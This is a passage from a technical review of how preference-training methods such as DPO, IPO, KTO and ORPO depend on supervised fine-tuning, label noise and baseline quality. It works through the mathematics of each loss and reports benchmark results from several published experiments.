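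The weight KTO gives an example depends on how far the answer's probability has moved from the reference, not on the probability itself. If a weak baseline gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.1%, r is still zero when training begins, and KTO gives the example its full weight. That weight falls only if training on other examples makes "Canberra" less likely. Which labels KTO ignores therefore depends on the rest of the data. When four labels in five are right, the wrong ones tend to lose weight. When a judge's preference for long answers decides 81 pairs in a hundred, as it did for the weak baseline in the four-candidate example, the correct labels could lose weight instead.

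### Following the majority of labels

Suppose a share *e* of the labels on a good answer wrongly call it undesirable. With both class weights equal to 1, the average loss is

(1 − e)(1 − s) + es = (1 − 2e)(1 − s) + e

Wrong labels scale down the loss and add a constant to it. At e = 0.2, the gradient for each answer is 40% smaller but keeps its direction. Above e = 0.5, the direction reverses, as it does for DPO and IPO.

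Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study losses with this property in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They call these losses symmetric because the losses for a right and a wrong label always add up to the same number. They prove that randomly reversing fewer than half the labels does not change which of two solutions has the lower average loss. Their method applies KTO's sigmoid shape to the margin of a pair. It is not KTO, but it allows a comparison with DPO in which only the shape of the loss differs.

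Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct was fine-tuned on chosen answers, then trained for one pass on 20,000 pairs from each of two datasets, with some labels reversed at random. GPT-4o-mini compared the resulting answers with reference answers for helpfulness. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

| Labels reversed | Anthropic HH, DPO | Anthropic HH, sigmoid | UltraFeedback, DPO | UltraFeedback, sigmoid |
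|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 85.8 | 60.3 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 81.8 | 84.4 | 58.3 | 63.5 |
| 40% | 79.6 | 82.1 | 55.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss was more robust to reversed labels on both datasets, but about half of its final lead was already there with no labels reversed. DPO also lost only about five points when 40% of labels were wrong. This may be because training lasted only one pass, which gives a model far less opportunity to memorise wrong labels than a hundred passes would. In a separate test, Nishimori and colleagues trained small image models for a hundred passes to tell which of two handwritten digits was larger. With 30% of labels reversed, DPO's logistic loss reached 66% accuracy and the sigmoid loss reached 81%.

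The proof assumes that errors are equally likely on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make more mistakes when the answers are similar. A judge who prefers longer answers also violates the assumption, because that judge's errors depend on the answers' lengths.

KTO's average loss also has no natural stopping point. If most labels favour an answer, the loss keeps falling as r rises, however narrow the majority. DPO settles at a margin that reflects the share of labels on each side. Suppose 60% of labels prefer "Canberra" to "Sydney", β is 0.1, and a weak reference makes "Sydney" 500 times as likely. DPO's best solution raises the odds of "Canberra" about 58-fold, which leaves "Sydney" nearly nine times as likely. The *KTO* paper proves that, with only two possible answers, equal class weights and a fixed reference point, each KTO update raises the majority's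 answer relative to the minority's. The proof doesn't guarantee that "Canberra" overtakes "Sydney", but if it did, KTO's weights would still be at about nine-tenths of their starting value at that point.

This is an advantage when the reference model is poor, if most labels are right. It is a drawback where people genuinely disagree, because KTO pushes the model towards the majority's answer as though everyone shared that preference.

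### The same first step as DPO

At the start of training, r and z₀ are zero for every answer, so s is one half. If the class weights are equal and both answers of a pair are in the batch, KTO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, each with strength β/4. DPO pushes them in the same directions with strength β/2, and the learning rate can make up for the difference. A reversed pair, or a pair of two wrong answers, therefore moves both models the same way at first.

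Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, prove a related result for APO-Zero, which is KTO's loss with z₀ fixed at zero and equal class weights. As β approaches zero, the direction of its gradient approaches that of DPO's. A small β keeps the scaled values near zero, so the weights stay close to where they started. The *KTO* paper recommends a lower β to reduce underfitting, but this therefore also removes much of the protection against wrong labels.

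The similarity extends to likelihood displacement, the fall in the chosen answer's probability that Razin and colleagues studied in DPO and IPO. KTO should resist it, because its loss depends on each answer's own log-ratio and not only on the margin, but early in training the loss differs very little between outcomes with the same margin. Suppose β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0. If the chosen answer's probability halves and the rejected one's falls to an eighth, the two KTO losses add up to 0.9655. If the chosen answer's probability doubles and the rejected one's halves, the margin is the same and the losses add up to 0.9654. Raising λ_D makes the loss favour the second outcome more clearly, but it also pushes the model harder towards chosen answers that are wrong.

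### Discarding a bad chosen answer

KTO also has a practical advantage when both answers in a pair are bad. If the judge picks "Sydney" over "Melbourne", a developer using DPO can train on the pair or throw it away. With KTO, the developer can label both answers undesirable and take desirable answers from people or a stronger model, even if those answers are to different prompts.

This only works if the judge can rate an answer as bad, not merely as worse than another. A developer who splits existing pairs doesn't get this benefit, because "Sydney" then enters the data as a desirable answer. *KTO* splits pairs this way in most of its experiments and calls the method naive.

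A weak baseline would also produce few desirable answers. If 5% of its answers are correct, sampling four for each of 100 prompts gives about 20 correct answers and 380 wrong ones. The *KTO* paper recommends choosing the class weights so that the desirable answers' total weight is between 1 and 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones. If the undesirable weight λ_U is 1, the desirable weight λ_D would have to be between 19 and 28.5, and any wrong answer mislabeled as desirable would get that weight too.

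The paper tested a milder imbalance by discarding 90% of the desirable answers and setting λ_D to 13.33. Llama-7B trained with KTO on this data still outperformed the same model trained with DPO. The researchers also used KTO to train Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant conversation dataset, keeping only one answer per prompt. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to the dataset's own in 63.1% of cases, compared with 60.0% for DPO on the full pairs. The margins of error were near 3.7 points, so the difference may be due to chance, but KTO used 72% less data. These tests show that KTO can work with few desirable answers, but not whether it can work with poor ones, because the remaining answers came from the same public datasets.

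In *MR-ALIGN*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied KTO to unpaired data. They collected 4,830 desirable and 2,143 undesirable reasoning traces from Qwen3-8B, and the two classes came from different questions. A trace was desirable if the model answered correctly with reasoning and wrongly without it, and undesirable if the opposite happened. They compared KTO with plain SFT on three models, two of which appear below with their accuracy on two sets of factual questions.

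| Model and test | Before | After SFT | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, NQ-Open | 34.1% | 34.4% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, SciQ | 67.1% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, NQ-Open | 2.9% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, SciQ | 13.6% | 36.1% | 28.5% |

KTO was slightly better than SFT for the model that already did fairly well, but SFT was clearly better for the one that initially gave few correct answers. A model that rarely gives good answers may first need to learn by imitating them.

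### ORPO's supervised term

ORPO makes that copying part of preference training. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, began from a weakness of SFT. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the chosen answers from Anthropic's HH dataset, and found that the rejected answers became more likely too. They therefore added a penalty to the supervised loss:

ORPO loss = −log P(y_w | x) − λ log σ(log [odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x)])

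Here P is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, and the odds are P / (1 − P). The three-token answer with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has P = 0.71 and odds of about 2.5. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to KTO's class weights. Hong and colleagues chose odds over a plain ratio of probabilities because, in their tests, the plain ratio lowered the probabilities of rejected answers too sharply while the model was still learning the task.

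The gradient gives these pushes on the two values of log P:

Push on the chosen answer = 1 + λδ / (1 − P_w)

Push on the rejected answer = −λδ / (1 − P_l)

where δ = odds(y_l) / [odds(y_w) + odds(y_l)]. The 1 comes from the supervised term. The factor δ is near 1 when the model strongly favours the rejected answer and near 0 when it favours the chosen one. Hong and colleagues write that the denominators amplify the gradient when an answer is unlikely, but by their own formula the factor 1 / (1 − P) grows as the answer becomes more likely.

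Suppose the better answer has P = 0.3, the worse one has P = 0.6, and λ is 0.1. With a correct label, ORPO pushes the better answer up with strength 1.11 and the worse one down with strength 0.19. With a reversed label, it pushes the worse answer up with strength 1.06 and the better one down with strength 0.03. The penalty has little effect in either case, and the model mainly learns to write the answer the judge chose.

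ORPO's results therefore depend heavily on who wrote the chosen answers. If people or a stronger model wrote them, the supervised term teaches a weak model what it would have learned in the missing SFT stage, and no reference model keeps it close to its weak starting point. If the weak baseline wrote them, the same term trains the model to repeat the baseline's faults. In the four-candidate example, 85 of the weak baseline's 100 chosen answers were wrong, compared with about 30 for the strong baseline.

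Copying the chosen answers need not make the weak model worse. Only 5% of its original answers were correct, compared with 15% of the answers the judge chose, so a model that reproduced the chosen answers would improve. But little in the training would push it far beyond 15% in one round. If the judge prefers longer answers, the model would also learn to write long wrong answers, because the supervised term rewards everything the chosen answers have in common.

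Even with good data, the supervised term does not always keep the chosen answers likely. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with three values of λ. At 0.1 and 0.5, the chosen answers became more likely. At 1.0, they became less likely along with the rejected ones, much as in DPO. The model trained at 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on open-ended tasks such as role play. With a small λ, the chosen answers stay likely, but the method is close to plain SFT.

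### The original tests without SFT

The claim that KTO and ORPO depend less on the baseline comes from their 2024 papers. The experiments in both papers used existing public datasets, so they tested the baseline as a starting point for training but not as a source of answers.

*KTO* tested two families of pretrained models, Pythia (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and Llama (7 to 30 billion), on a mixture of three preference datasets. Each model went through preference training both with and without SFT beforehand, and GPT-4 compared its answers with the SFT target answers. Without SFT, KTO beat DPO at all three Llama sizes, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters. For the two larger Llama models, KTO alone did about as well as SFT followed by KTO, and KTO was the only method tested that could skip SFT in this way. Among the Pythia models, KTO and DPO did not differ significantly.

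A later version of the paper adds results for Llama-3 8B trained on UltraFeedback. KTO alone scored 11.3 on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction-following, and 57.9 on GSM8K. With SFT first, the scores were 10.6 and 60.2. Skipping SFT did little harm, but the comparison doesn't include DPO, so it can't show that skipping SFT would have hurt DPO more.

Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with SFT followed by DPO. For three sizes of OPT, a reward model judged which method's answers were better.

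| Model | ORPO's wins over SFT and DPO, Anthropic HH | ORPO's wins over SFT and DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| OPT-350M | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.9% | 57.8% |

They also trained larger models on UltraFeedback and measured how often GPT-4 models chose the trained models' answers over those of text-davinci-003 (AlpacaEval 1) and GPT-4 (AlpacaEval 2).

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
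|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO alone | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT then DPO (Zephyr β) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO alone | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral-7B, ORPO alone on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

For Llama-2 7B, ORPO scored 81.3% and 9.4%, while SFT followed by DPO produced a model whose output they could not evaluate.

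The methods received unequal amounts of training in the Phi-2 and Llama-2 comparisons. SFT made one pass through the data, and DPO made up to three but usually stopped after the first or second. ORPO made up to ten, and Hong and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data. Its supervised term may have been trained on the chosen answers many more times than the SFT stage was, so some of ORPO's apparently decisive lead may come from extra supervised training. Against Zephyr β, a competently trained model released by another team, ORPO trained on the original data won one test and lost the other. ORPO improved with cleaned data, which fits the prediction that it depends on its chosen answers.

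The 2024 *ORPO* paper also did not test ORPO after SFT. Its results show that ORPO alone may beat SFT followed by DPO, but they don't rule out that ORPO would benefit from a separate SFT stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that it did.

In both papers, the new method showed no advantage over DPO in the less capable models. KTO outperformed DPO in the Llama models but not the Pythia ones, and ORPO did so at 1.3 billion parameters but not at 125 or 350 million. The *KTO* paper says that developers can skip SFT when the pretrained model is good enough, which offers little reassurance to someone whose baseline is weak because the pretrained model is weak.

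### Predictions for the two roles

The table lists predictions derived from the mathematics of the four losses, not from experiments. The middle column assumes that good answers come from another source, and the last column assumes that an adequate starting model trains on a weak model's answers.

| Method | Weak starting point, good answers | Adequate starting point, weak answers |
|---|---|---|
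| DPO | Sensitive: can overcome a poor reference, but may make unlikely answers even less likely | Sensitive: gives more weight to wrong labels that the model contradicts |
| IPO | Most sensitive: can stop while the wrong answer is still more likely | Less sensitive to a few wrong labels, but cannot supply missing good answers |
| KTO | Somewhat less sensitive than DPO if most labels are right, though its first steps are the same | Least sensitive if the judge can reject both answers and good ones come from elsewhere; otherwise close to DPO at first |
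| ORPO | Least sensitive: teaches the chosen answers directly | Most sensitive: copies the chosen answers, including their faults |

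## Experiments that change the starting model

The simplest way to test how much a method depends on its starting model is to run it twice on the same pairs, once from a fine-tuned model and once from a pretrained model that has had no SFT. In one such test, skipping SFT hurt DPO and IPO far more than KTO. That test did not include ORPO. In a later one, ORPO also did better after SFT, though only in a modified form.

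### Mistral-7B with and without SFT

*Insights into Alignment* compared two versions of Mistral-7B, an open model from 2023. One had no supervised fine-tuning, and the other was fine-tuned on UltraChat, a set of about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both were then trained for one pass over the 63,000 preference pairs in UltraFeedback with the same settings, including a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and β = 0.1. The main benchmark was MT-Bench, which has 160 questions, including follow-ups, on eight subjects. GPT-4 scores the answers out of ten.

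The researchers compared DPO, IPO, KTO and a related method, Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), whose loss is

CPO loss = −log σ(β log π(y_w | x) − β log π(y_l | x)) − log π(y_w | x)

CPO is the method in this experiment most similar to ORPO, because both add a preference term to the SFT loss and use no reference model.

| Method | MT-Bench after SFT | MT-Bench from the raw model | Change |
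|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 6.75 | 4.92 | −1.83 |
| IPO | 6.18 | 3.11 | −3.07 |
| KTO | 6.65 | 6.10 | −0.55 |
| CPO | 6.40 | 6.06 | −0.34 |

The mathematics of the losses predicts this order when the starting model is weak and the answers are good, if CPO is taken as a substitute for ORPO.

In *All Knowledge You Need about DPO and its Variants*, a different draft of the same study, Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024) report that the fine-tuned model scored 5.94 before any preference training. Raw Mistral trained with KTO or CPO scored slightly higher, so for conversation a single pass through the preference pairs could replace the SFT stage. Raw Mistral trained with DPO or IPO scored lower than the fine-tuned model, so SFT alone would have been better. The study of a 350-million-parameter model described earlier also found that DPO alone did worse than SFT. Saeidi and colleagues note that the developers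 of Zephyr had already reported that DPO needs SFT first.

The paper gives no margins of error. If the scores of individual answers have a standard deviation of 2.5, an average over 160 answers has a standard error of about 0.2. The drops for DPO and IPO are far larger than that, but CPO's drop could be due to chance, and so could the small gap between CPO and KTO. The paper's text ranks KTO first on MT-Bench after SFT, while its chart shows DPO ahead by 0.1, a difference too small to be a reason to prefer either.

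KTO's result is harder to explain than CPO's, because KTO has no supervised term and its first training step points in the same direction as DPO's. The two losses differ more once the model has moved far from its starting point, and a raw model has to move further. Suppose β = 0.1 and z₀ = 0, and training lowers the chosen answer's log-probability by 40 and the rejected one's by 80. The margin is then 40, as it would be if the chosen answer had risen by 20 and the rejected one had fallen by 20. DPO's loss is 0.018 in both cases, but KTO's losses for the two answers add up to 0.98 in the first case and 0.24 in the second. KTO therefore penalises a large fall in the chosen answer's probability even when the margin, and so DPO's loss, stays the same. This may be why KTO worked better on the raw model, but the explanation is untested because the study reports benchmark scores and not the answers'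 probabilities.

### Two drafts with different verdicts on IPO

The two drafts seem to contradict each other about IPO. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that IPO and KTO work well without SFT, and report a score of 7.60 for IPO. *Insights into Alignment* names KTO and CPO as the methods that can skip SFT, and reports 3.11 for IPO.

Both scores can be correct, because "without SFT" refers to different starting models. The run that scored 7.60 started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. The researchers had skipped only their own SFT stage. The run that scored 3.11 started from raw Mistral-7B, so it is the relevant one for weak baselines. *Insights into Alignment*, as the study was titled when it appeared at a workshop in July 2025, reports the two cases separately and adds a DPO run from the instruction-tuned model. Together, the runs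 cover three starting points for each method.

| Training | Raw model | After SFT on UltraChat | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on UltraChat, no preference training | – | 5.94 | 7.47 |
| DPO | 4.92 | 6.75 | 7.51 |
| IPO | 3.11 | 6.18 | 7.60 |
| KTO | 6.10 | 6.65 | 7.51 |
| CPO | 6.06 | 6.40 | 7.08 |

The choice of loss mattered a great deal when training started from the raw model, where the best and worst methods are three points apart. It hardly mattered from the instruction-tuned model, where DPO, IPO and KTO all finish within 0.13 of plain SFT, so nearly all of their final score probably comes from the starting model. IPO has the lowest score from the two weaker starting points and the highest from the strongest, though its lead there is tiny.

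Starting from the instruction-tuned model also improved the answers to follow-up questions. After SFT on UltraChat, KTO scored 7.14 on opening questions and 6.16 on follow-ups, a gap of 0.98. The gap was only 0.30 when KTO started from the instruction-tuned model, and the other methods' gaps narrowed too. Some of this improvement may not come from fine-tuning, because the instruction-tuned model is version 0.2 and the raw model is version 0.1, so their pretraining may also differ.

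The drafts also disagree on CPO's average score after SFT, but this conflict is easy to settle. *Insights into Alignment* gives 6.4. Saeidi and colleagues list 6.65, but their own scores for opening and follow-up answers, 6.61 and 6.18, average 6.4. The drafts give different batch sizes too, 16 and 8, for runs with identical scores after SFT, so anyone repeating the experiment cannot be sure which was used.

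### What IPO's target asks of a raw model

IPO's very low score may be partly due to how the software computed the margin. *Insights into Alignment* defines the margin using the probabilities of whole answers, which means summing the log-probabilities of all their tokens. Code can also average the log-probabilities over the tokens, as Gorbatovski and colleagues do in their notation for every method. The Mistral paper names its software library and its value of β, but does not specify whether the code summed or averaged.

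With β = 0.1 in place of τ, IPO's target margin is 5. For two answers of 200 tokens each, a summed margin of 5 is only 0.025 per token. An averaged margin of 5 equals a summed margin of 1,000, which requires shifting the balance between the chosen and rejected answers by a factor of about 148 at every token.

Either version could produce a bad score from a raw model, for opposite reasons. If the code summed, IPO could reach its target after very small changes to the model, which would still continue text much as it did after pretraining. If the code averaged, IPO would keep changing the model long after it had learned to prefer the chosen answers, and the model's writing could break down. A score for raw Mistral before preference training would help distinguish these cases, but the paper's tables don't include one.

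The 3.11 result is for IPO at one setting of β, and a different β might have done much better. This experiment alone is not enough to conclude that IPO needs SFT more than DPO does. On fine-tuned models, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β for each method, and IPO did as well as DPO. They did not tune IPO separately for a raw model.

### Skipping SFT raised most other scores

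In *Insights into Alignment*, models that skipped SFT did better than models that went through it on nearly every test other than MT-Bench. MT-Bench measures conversation, which is what a raw model is worst at. The other tests include TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and MMLU, which tests knowledge of many academic subjects.

| Training | GSM8K (mathematics) | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average of seven reasoning tests |
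|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.8 | 43.7 | 60.9 | 66.1 |
| DPO after SFT | 30.6 | 44.8 | 59.9 | 68.3 |
| DPO from raw | 36.0 | 51.2 | 63.1 | 70.6 |
| IPO after SFT | 31.3 | 41.4 | 59.9 | 67.2 |
| IPO from raw | 19.9 | 52.3 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| KTO after SFT | 34.7 | 45.9 | 59.5 | 68.8 |
| KTO from raw | 42.2 | 53.0 | 62.3 | 71.1 |
| CPO after SFT | 27.9 | 45.1 | 59.1 | 67.0 |
| CPO from raw | 34.2 | 50.0 | 62.6 | 69.1 |

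(The reasoning averages come from the seven individual scores. The paper prints 65.6 for DPO after SFT, which does not match them.)

IPO's mathematics score is the only one of the sixteen that fell when the researchers left out SFT. DPO lost almost two points in conversation but gained more than five in mathematics.

The format of the tests explains part of this. In most of them, the evaluator compares the probabilities a model gives to a list of possible answers, so the model never has to write one. GSM8K requires a written solution, but the prompt includes five worked examples that a raw model can imitate. MT-Bench gives no examples, and a model that rambles or invents the user's next message loses marks. The raw model trained with IPO did badly on the two tests that require writing and well on the multiple-choice ones, which suggests that training damaged its writing, or failed to improve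 it, while leaving its knowledge intact.

SFT on UltraChat may also have reduced some of Mistral's abilities in ways that preference training did not reverse. On MMLU, all four preference-training methods scored below the SFT model when they started from it, but above it when they started from the base model. The table doesn't include the base model's own scores, so it is unclear how much of this difference reflects a gain from preference training and how much reflects any loss from SFT.

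Whether a starting model is weak therefore depends on the task. Raw Mistral was a weak starting point for a conversational assistant but a good one for answering multiple-choice questions. A developer who looked only at multiple-choice tests would conclude that DPO works best without SFT.

### ORPO with a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether ORPO works better after SFT. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback in both stages, so the SFT stage added no new data. They also trained the raw model with ORPO for up to two passes, to match one pass of SFT and one of preference training. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 both use a stronger model to compare answers, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures below are corrected for length.

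| Starting model | Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Raw | ORPO, full loss | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| After SFT | ORPO, full loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| After SFT | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| After SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO from the raw model did more than twice as well as SFT alone, so it does combine the two stages in a useful way. But SFT followed by ORPO's preference term did much better again, and about as well as DPO. (The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are between 0.4 and 0.9 points.)

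ORPO's score rose when an SFT stage was added and ORPO's supervised term was removed. When ORPO kept that term, its score fell slightly after SFT, as the middle row shows. This complicates the usual interpretation that ORPO needs SFT. Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), a closely related method, followed the same pattern but gained less. It scored 14.5% from the raw model, 11.4% after SFT with its supervised term and 16.4% after SFT without it.

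Gorbatovski and colleagues had expected the supervised term to be dispensable after SFT. They show that ORPO's preference term can be written as

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l) + log[P_w(1 − P_l) + P_l(1 − P_w)]

where P_w and P_l are the length-adjusted probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Its first part, −log P_w, is already an SFT loss on the chosen answer. The last part stays the same if the two answers change places, so it carries no information about which one the judge preferred.

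The earlier formula for ORPO's pushes suggests why the extra supervised term might hinder training that starts from a fine-tuned model. With P_w = 0.3, P_l = 0.6 and λ = 1, the full loss pushes the chosen answer up with strength 2.11 and the rejected one down with strength 1.94. Without the supervised term, the upward push falls to 1.11 and the downward push is unchanged, so rejecting the worse answer makes up a larger part of the training. As the model learns to prefer the chosen answer, the preference term fades and the full loss turns back into ordinary SFT, which a raw model needs but a fine-tuned one has already had.

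The experiment supports the claim about ORPO in a narrow sense, since the published version of the method gained nothing from a fine-tuned baseline. But its insensitivity to the starting model was closer to a failure to benefit from a good one. A developer able to run SFT would have got a much better model by doing so and then using DPO or the modified ORPO.

The raw model's 14.8% may understate what ORPO can do. Its best settings were the highest learning rate (10⁻⁵), the largest λ (1.0) and the longer training time (two passes) that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, so better settings may lie outside the range they searched. Hong and colleagues had allowed ORPO up to ten passes. The comparison is fair for a fixed amount of training but does not establish ORPO's limit. It also lacks a DPO run from the raw model, so it cannot show whether DPO would have lost more than ORPO.

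### How much SFT is enough

In a second experiment, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied the amount of SFT data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately on seven subsets of UltraChat, from 1% (2,079 conversations) to 100% (207,865). They then applied eight preference methods to each of the seven fine-tuned models and to the model without fine-tuning.

Every method did worse starting from the raw model than starting from a model that had SFT on the full dataset. But SFT on 10% of UltraChat, or 20,786 conversations, gave nearly the same final quality as SFT on all of it. Increasing the subset from 3% to 5% of the data, an extra 4,157 conversations, more than doubled the final AlpacaEval 2 score. Each model made a single pass over its data, so a larger subset also meant more training steps, and the jump may reflect longer training as much as more varied data.

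The training settings put the raw model at a disadvantage. For each method, Gorbatovski and colleagues reused the settings that had worked best on fully fine-tuned models. These had learning rates of at most 10⁻⁶, but in their own ORPO experiment the raw model had done best at 10⁻⁵. A small learning rate suits a model that needs only slight adjustment, but may leave a raw model badly undertrained. The same problem could affect the models fine-tuned on 1% or 3% of the data, and may explain some of the sudden improvement at 5%.

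ORPO was at a further disadvantage because this experiment used only its preference term. When it started from the raw model, it had neither an SFT stage nor the supervised term meant to replace one. The finding that every method needs SFT therefore applies to DPO and IPO at the tested settings, but not to ORPO as published.

The Mistral experiment has a milder version of this problem. It used one learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, for both raw and fine-tuned models. That is within the range that Gorbatovski and colleagues searched for fine-tuned models, but only a twentieth of the rate that worked best for ORPO from raw Llama. KTO and CPO performed well at that rate, so it was not too low for every method, but DPO might have done somewhat better with a higher one.

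The finding that a little SFT is enough seems safer, since tuning the settings for the smaller subsets could only have improved their results. It also fits with how little preference training added after Mistral had gone through SFT. In Saeidi and colleagues' draft, DPO on 1,000 pairs raised the fine-tuned model's MT-Bench score from 5.94 to 6.61, and the full dataset raised it only to 6.75. Less than 2% of the pairs produced about five-sixths of the gain, and DPO scored highest with 5,000 pairs. *Insights into Alignment* reports that IPO, KTO and CPO also did best with between 1,000 and 10,000 pairs after SFT, and suggests that SFT had already done much of the alignment.

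These results suggest that if a developer's baseline is weak because it had little or no SFT, first training it on only ten or twenty thousand good conversations may remove most of the weakness. The choice between the four methods then matters less.

### Weaker and stronger pretrained models

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods on two models of different sizes, both fine-tuned on all of UltraChat, and tuned the settings separately for each method. They did not include KTO, but the results for APO-Zero, a simplified relative, give some idea of how KTO might have done. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 scores, again corrected for length.

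| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 5.0% | 10.3% |
| DPO | 11.4% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 11.2% | 28.2% |
| ORPO, preference term only | 10.7% | 28.3% |
| APO-Zero | 10.4% | 23.2% |

With the smaller model, the four methods scored within about a point of each other. KTO and ORPO should have scored highest here if they worked better with weak baselines, but they did not. With the larger model, DPO, IPO and ORPO each gained 16 to 18 points over SFT, while APO-Zero gained 13.

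APO-Zero thus depended least on the quality of the starting model, but only because it gained less from a good one. ORPO's preference term was the most sensitive of the four, adding 5.7 points on the smaller model and 18.0 on the larger. This comparison does not support the advice to use KTO or ORPO when the baseline is weak.

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the difference to capacity. DPO, IPO and ORPO compare two answers directly, while APO-Zero scores each one separately, and they suggest that a small model cannot make full use of the comparison. In a toy ranking task, direct comparison had no advantage in the smallest neural networks but became more accurate as the networks grew. If they are right, the limitation is in the pretrained model, and more SFT would not remove it. Their language model experiment cannot confirm this, because the larger model had a better SFT score as well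 as more parameters.

A cleaner comparison holds the pretrained model fixed and changes only the SFT data. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.7% after SFT on UltraFeedback and 10.3% after SFT on UltraChat. Training with ORPO's preference term, with its scaling parameter β left at 1, raised these scores to 24.1% and about 24.8%, respectively. DPO raised them to 23.4% and 26.8%. DPO appeared to benefit more from the stronger baseline, but the UltraChat experiment also used a more thorough search for good settings. Tuning β alone raised ORPO's score to 28.3%, so the settings mattered as much as the baseline in this comparison.

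### The same answers for every starting model

Both studies took their preference pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers came from other models. Skipping SFT made the starting model worse but didn't change the chosen and rejected answers. The experiments can therefore show how the methods perform from a weaker starting model, but cannot show how they perform when trained on poor answers generated by that model.

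Experiments that change the starting model for DPO, IPO and KTO also change the reference model. A raw reference cannot ruin training by itself, because KTO presumably used one in the Mistral experiment and lost only half a point. A good reference also seems to add little once the starting model is good. After SFT on Llama, ORPO's preference term did as well as DPO on AlpacaEval 2 without using a reference. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train a fine-tuned model with a raw reference, and a raw model with a fine-tuned reference.

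SFT also affects how probable the fixed answers are. A raw model is likely to give low probability to both answers in a conversational pair, and Ren and Sutherland's work suggests that pushing down an improbable answer can damage the model broadly. SFT on UltraChat teaches the model to write in roughly the style of UltraFeedback's answers, which brings the pairs closer to being on-policy. Some of SFT's benefit to DPO may come from this closer match rather than from better abilities. The supervised terms in ORPO and CPO produce a similar match during preference training.

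Li and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the baseline may also have supplied answers. They trained models to detect software flaws and compared one epoch of SFT (a single pass through the data) with five. Relative to one epoch, five epochs raised the main score by 34.9% for DPO and 14.5% for ORPO. ORPO was ahead after one epoch and DPO after five, so ORPO's early lead must have been less than 18%.

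ORPO's smaller gain from the extra SFT could mean that DPO depends more on a strong baseline, since ORPO's supervised term may have some of the same effect as SFT. It could also come from a difference in training data. The formulas in the paper suggest that DPO trained on answers sampled from the baseline, while ORPO trained on a fixed dataset. If so, the extra SFT improved the starting point for both methods, but it also improved DPO's reference model and preference pairs.

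The better pairs alone could explain a large difference. In the four-candidate example, raising the baseline's share of correct answers from 5% to 40% raised the share of pairs with a correct answer chosen over an incorrect one from 15% to 68%. Li and colleagues could separate the effects by swapping the pairs. If DPO started from the five-epoch model but trained on the one-epoch model's answers, any remaining gain would come from the starting point and the reference. Running ORPO on the baseline's samples would show whether it is less sensitive than DPO or only had better answers to learn from.

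## Experiments that change the quality of the candidate answers

Researchers can test the starting model's role as a source of answers by keeping that model fixed and changing the preference pairs. Two 2025 studies did this by applying DPO to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. One concluded that good chosen answers matter most. The other improved the model with chosen answers that were about as good as the model's own or worse, because the rejected answers were even worse.

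### Better chosen answers and worse rejected ones

In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant 2, a public collection of conversations. They gathered five answers to each prompt, some from the datasets and some from Mistral models. They used a reward model's scores to sort each prompt's answers into tiers from best to worst, then ran DPO for two passes on pairs that combined answers from different tiers.

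The table shows the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three runs. The reward scores are mostly negative, so a chosen score closer to zero is better. The gap is the difference between the average scores of the two tiers.

| Chosen tier / rejected tier | Chosen score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | – | 12.7% |
| Best / high | −0.93 | 2.29 | 33.6% |
| Best / medium | −0.93 | 3.25 | 34.2% |
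| Best / low | −0.93 | 3.97 | 34.5% |
| Best / worst | −0.93 | 7.61 | 36.5% |
| High / worst | −3.22 | 5.32 | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | −4.18 | 4.36 | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | −4.90 | 3.64 | 25.8% |

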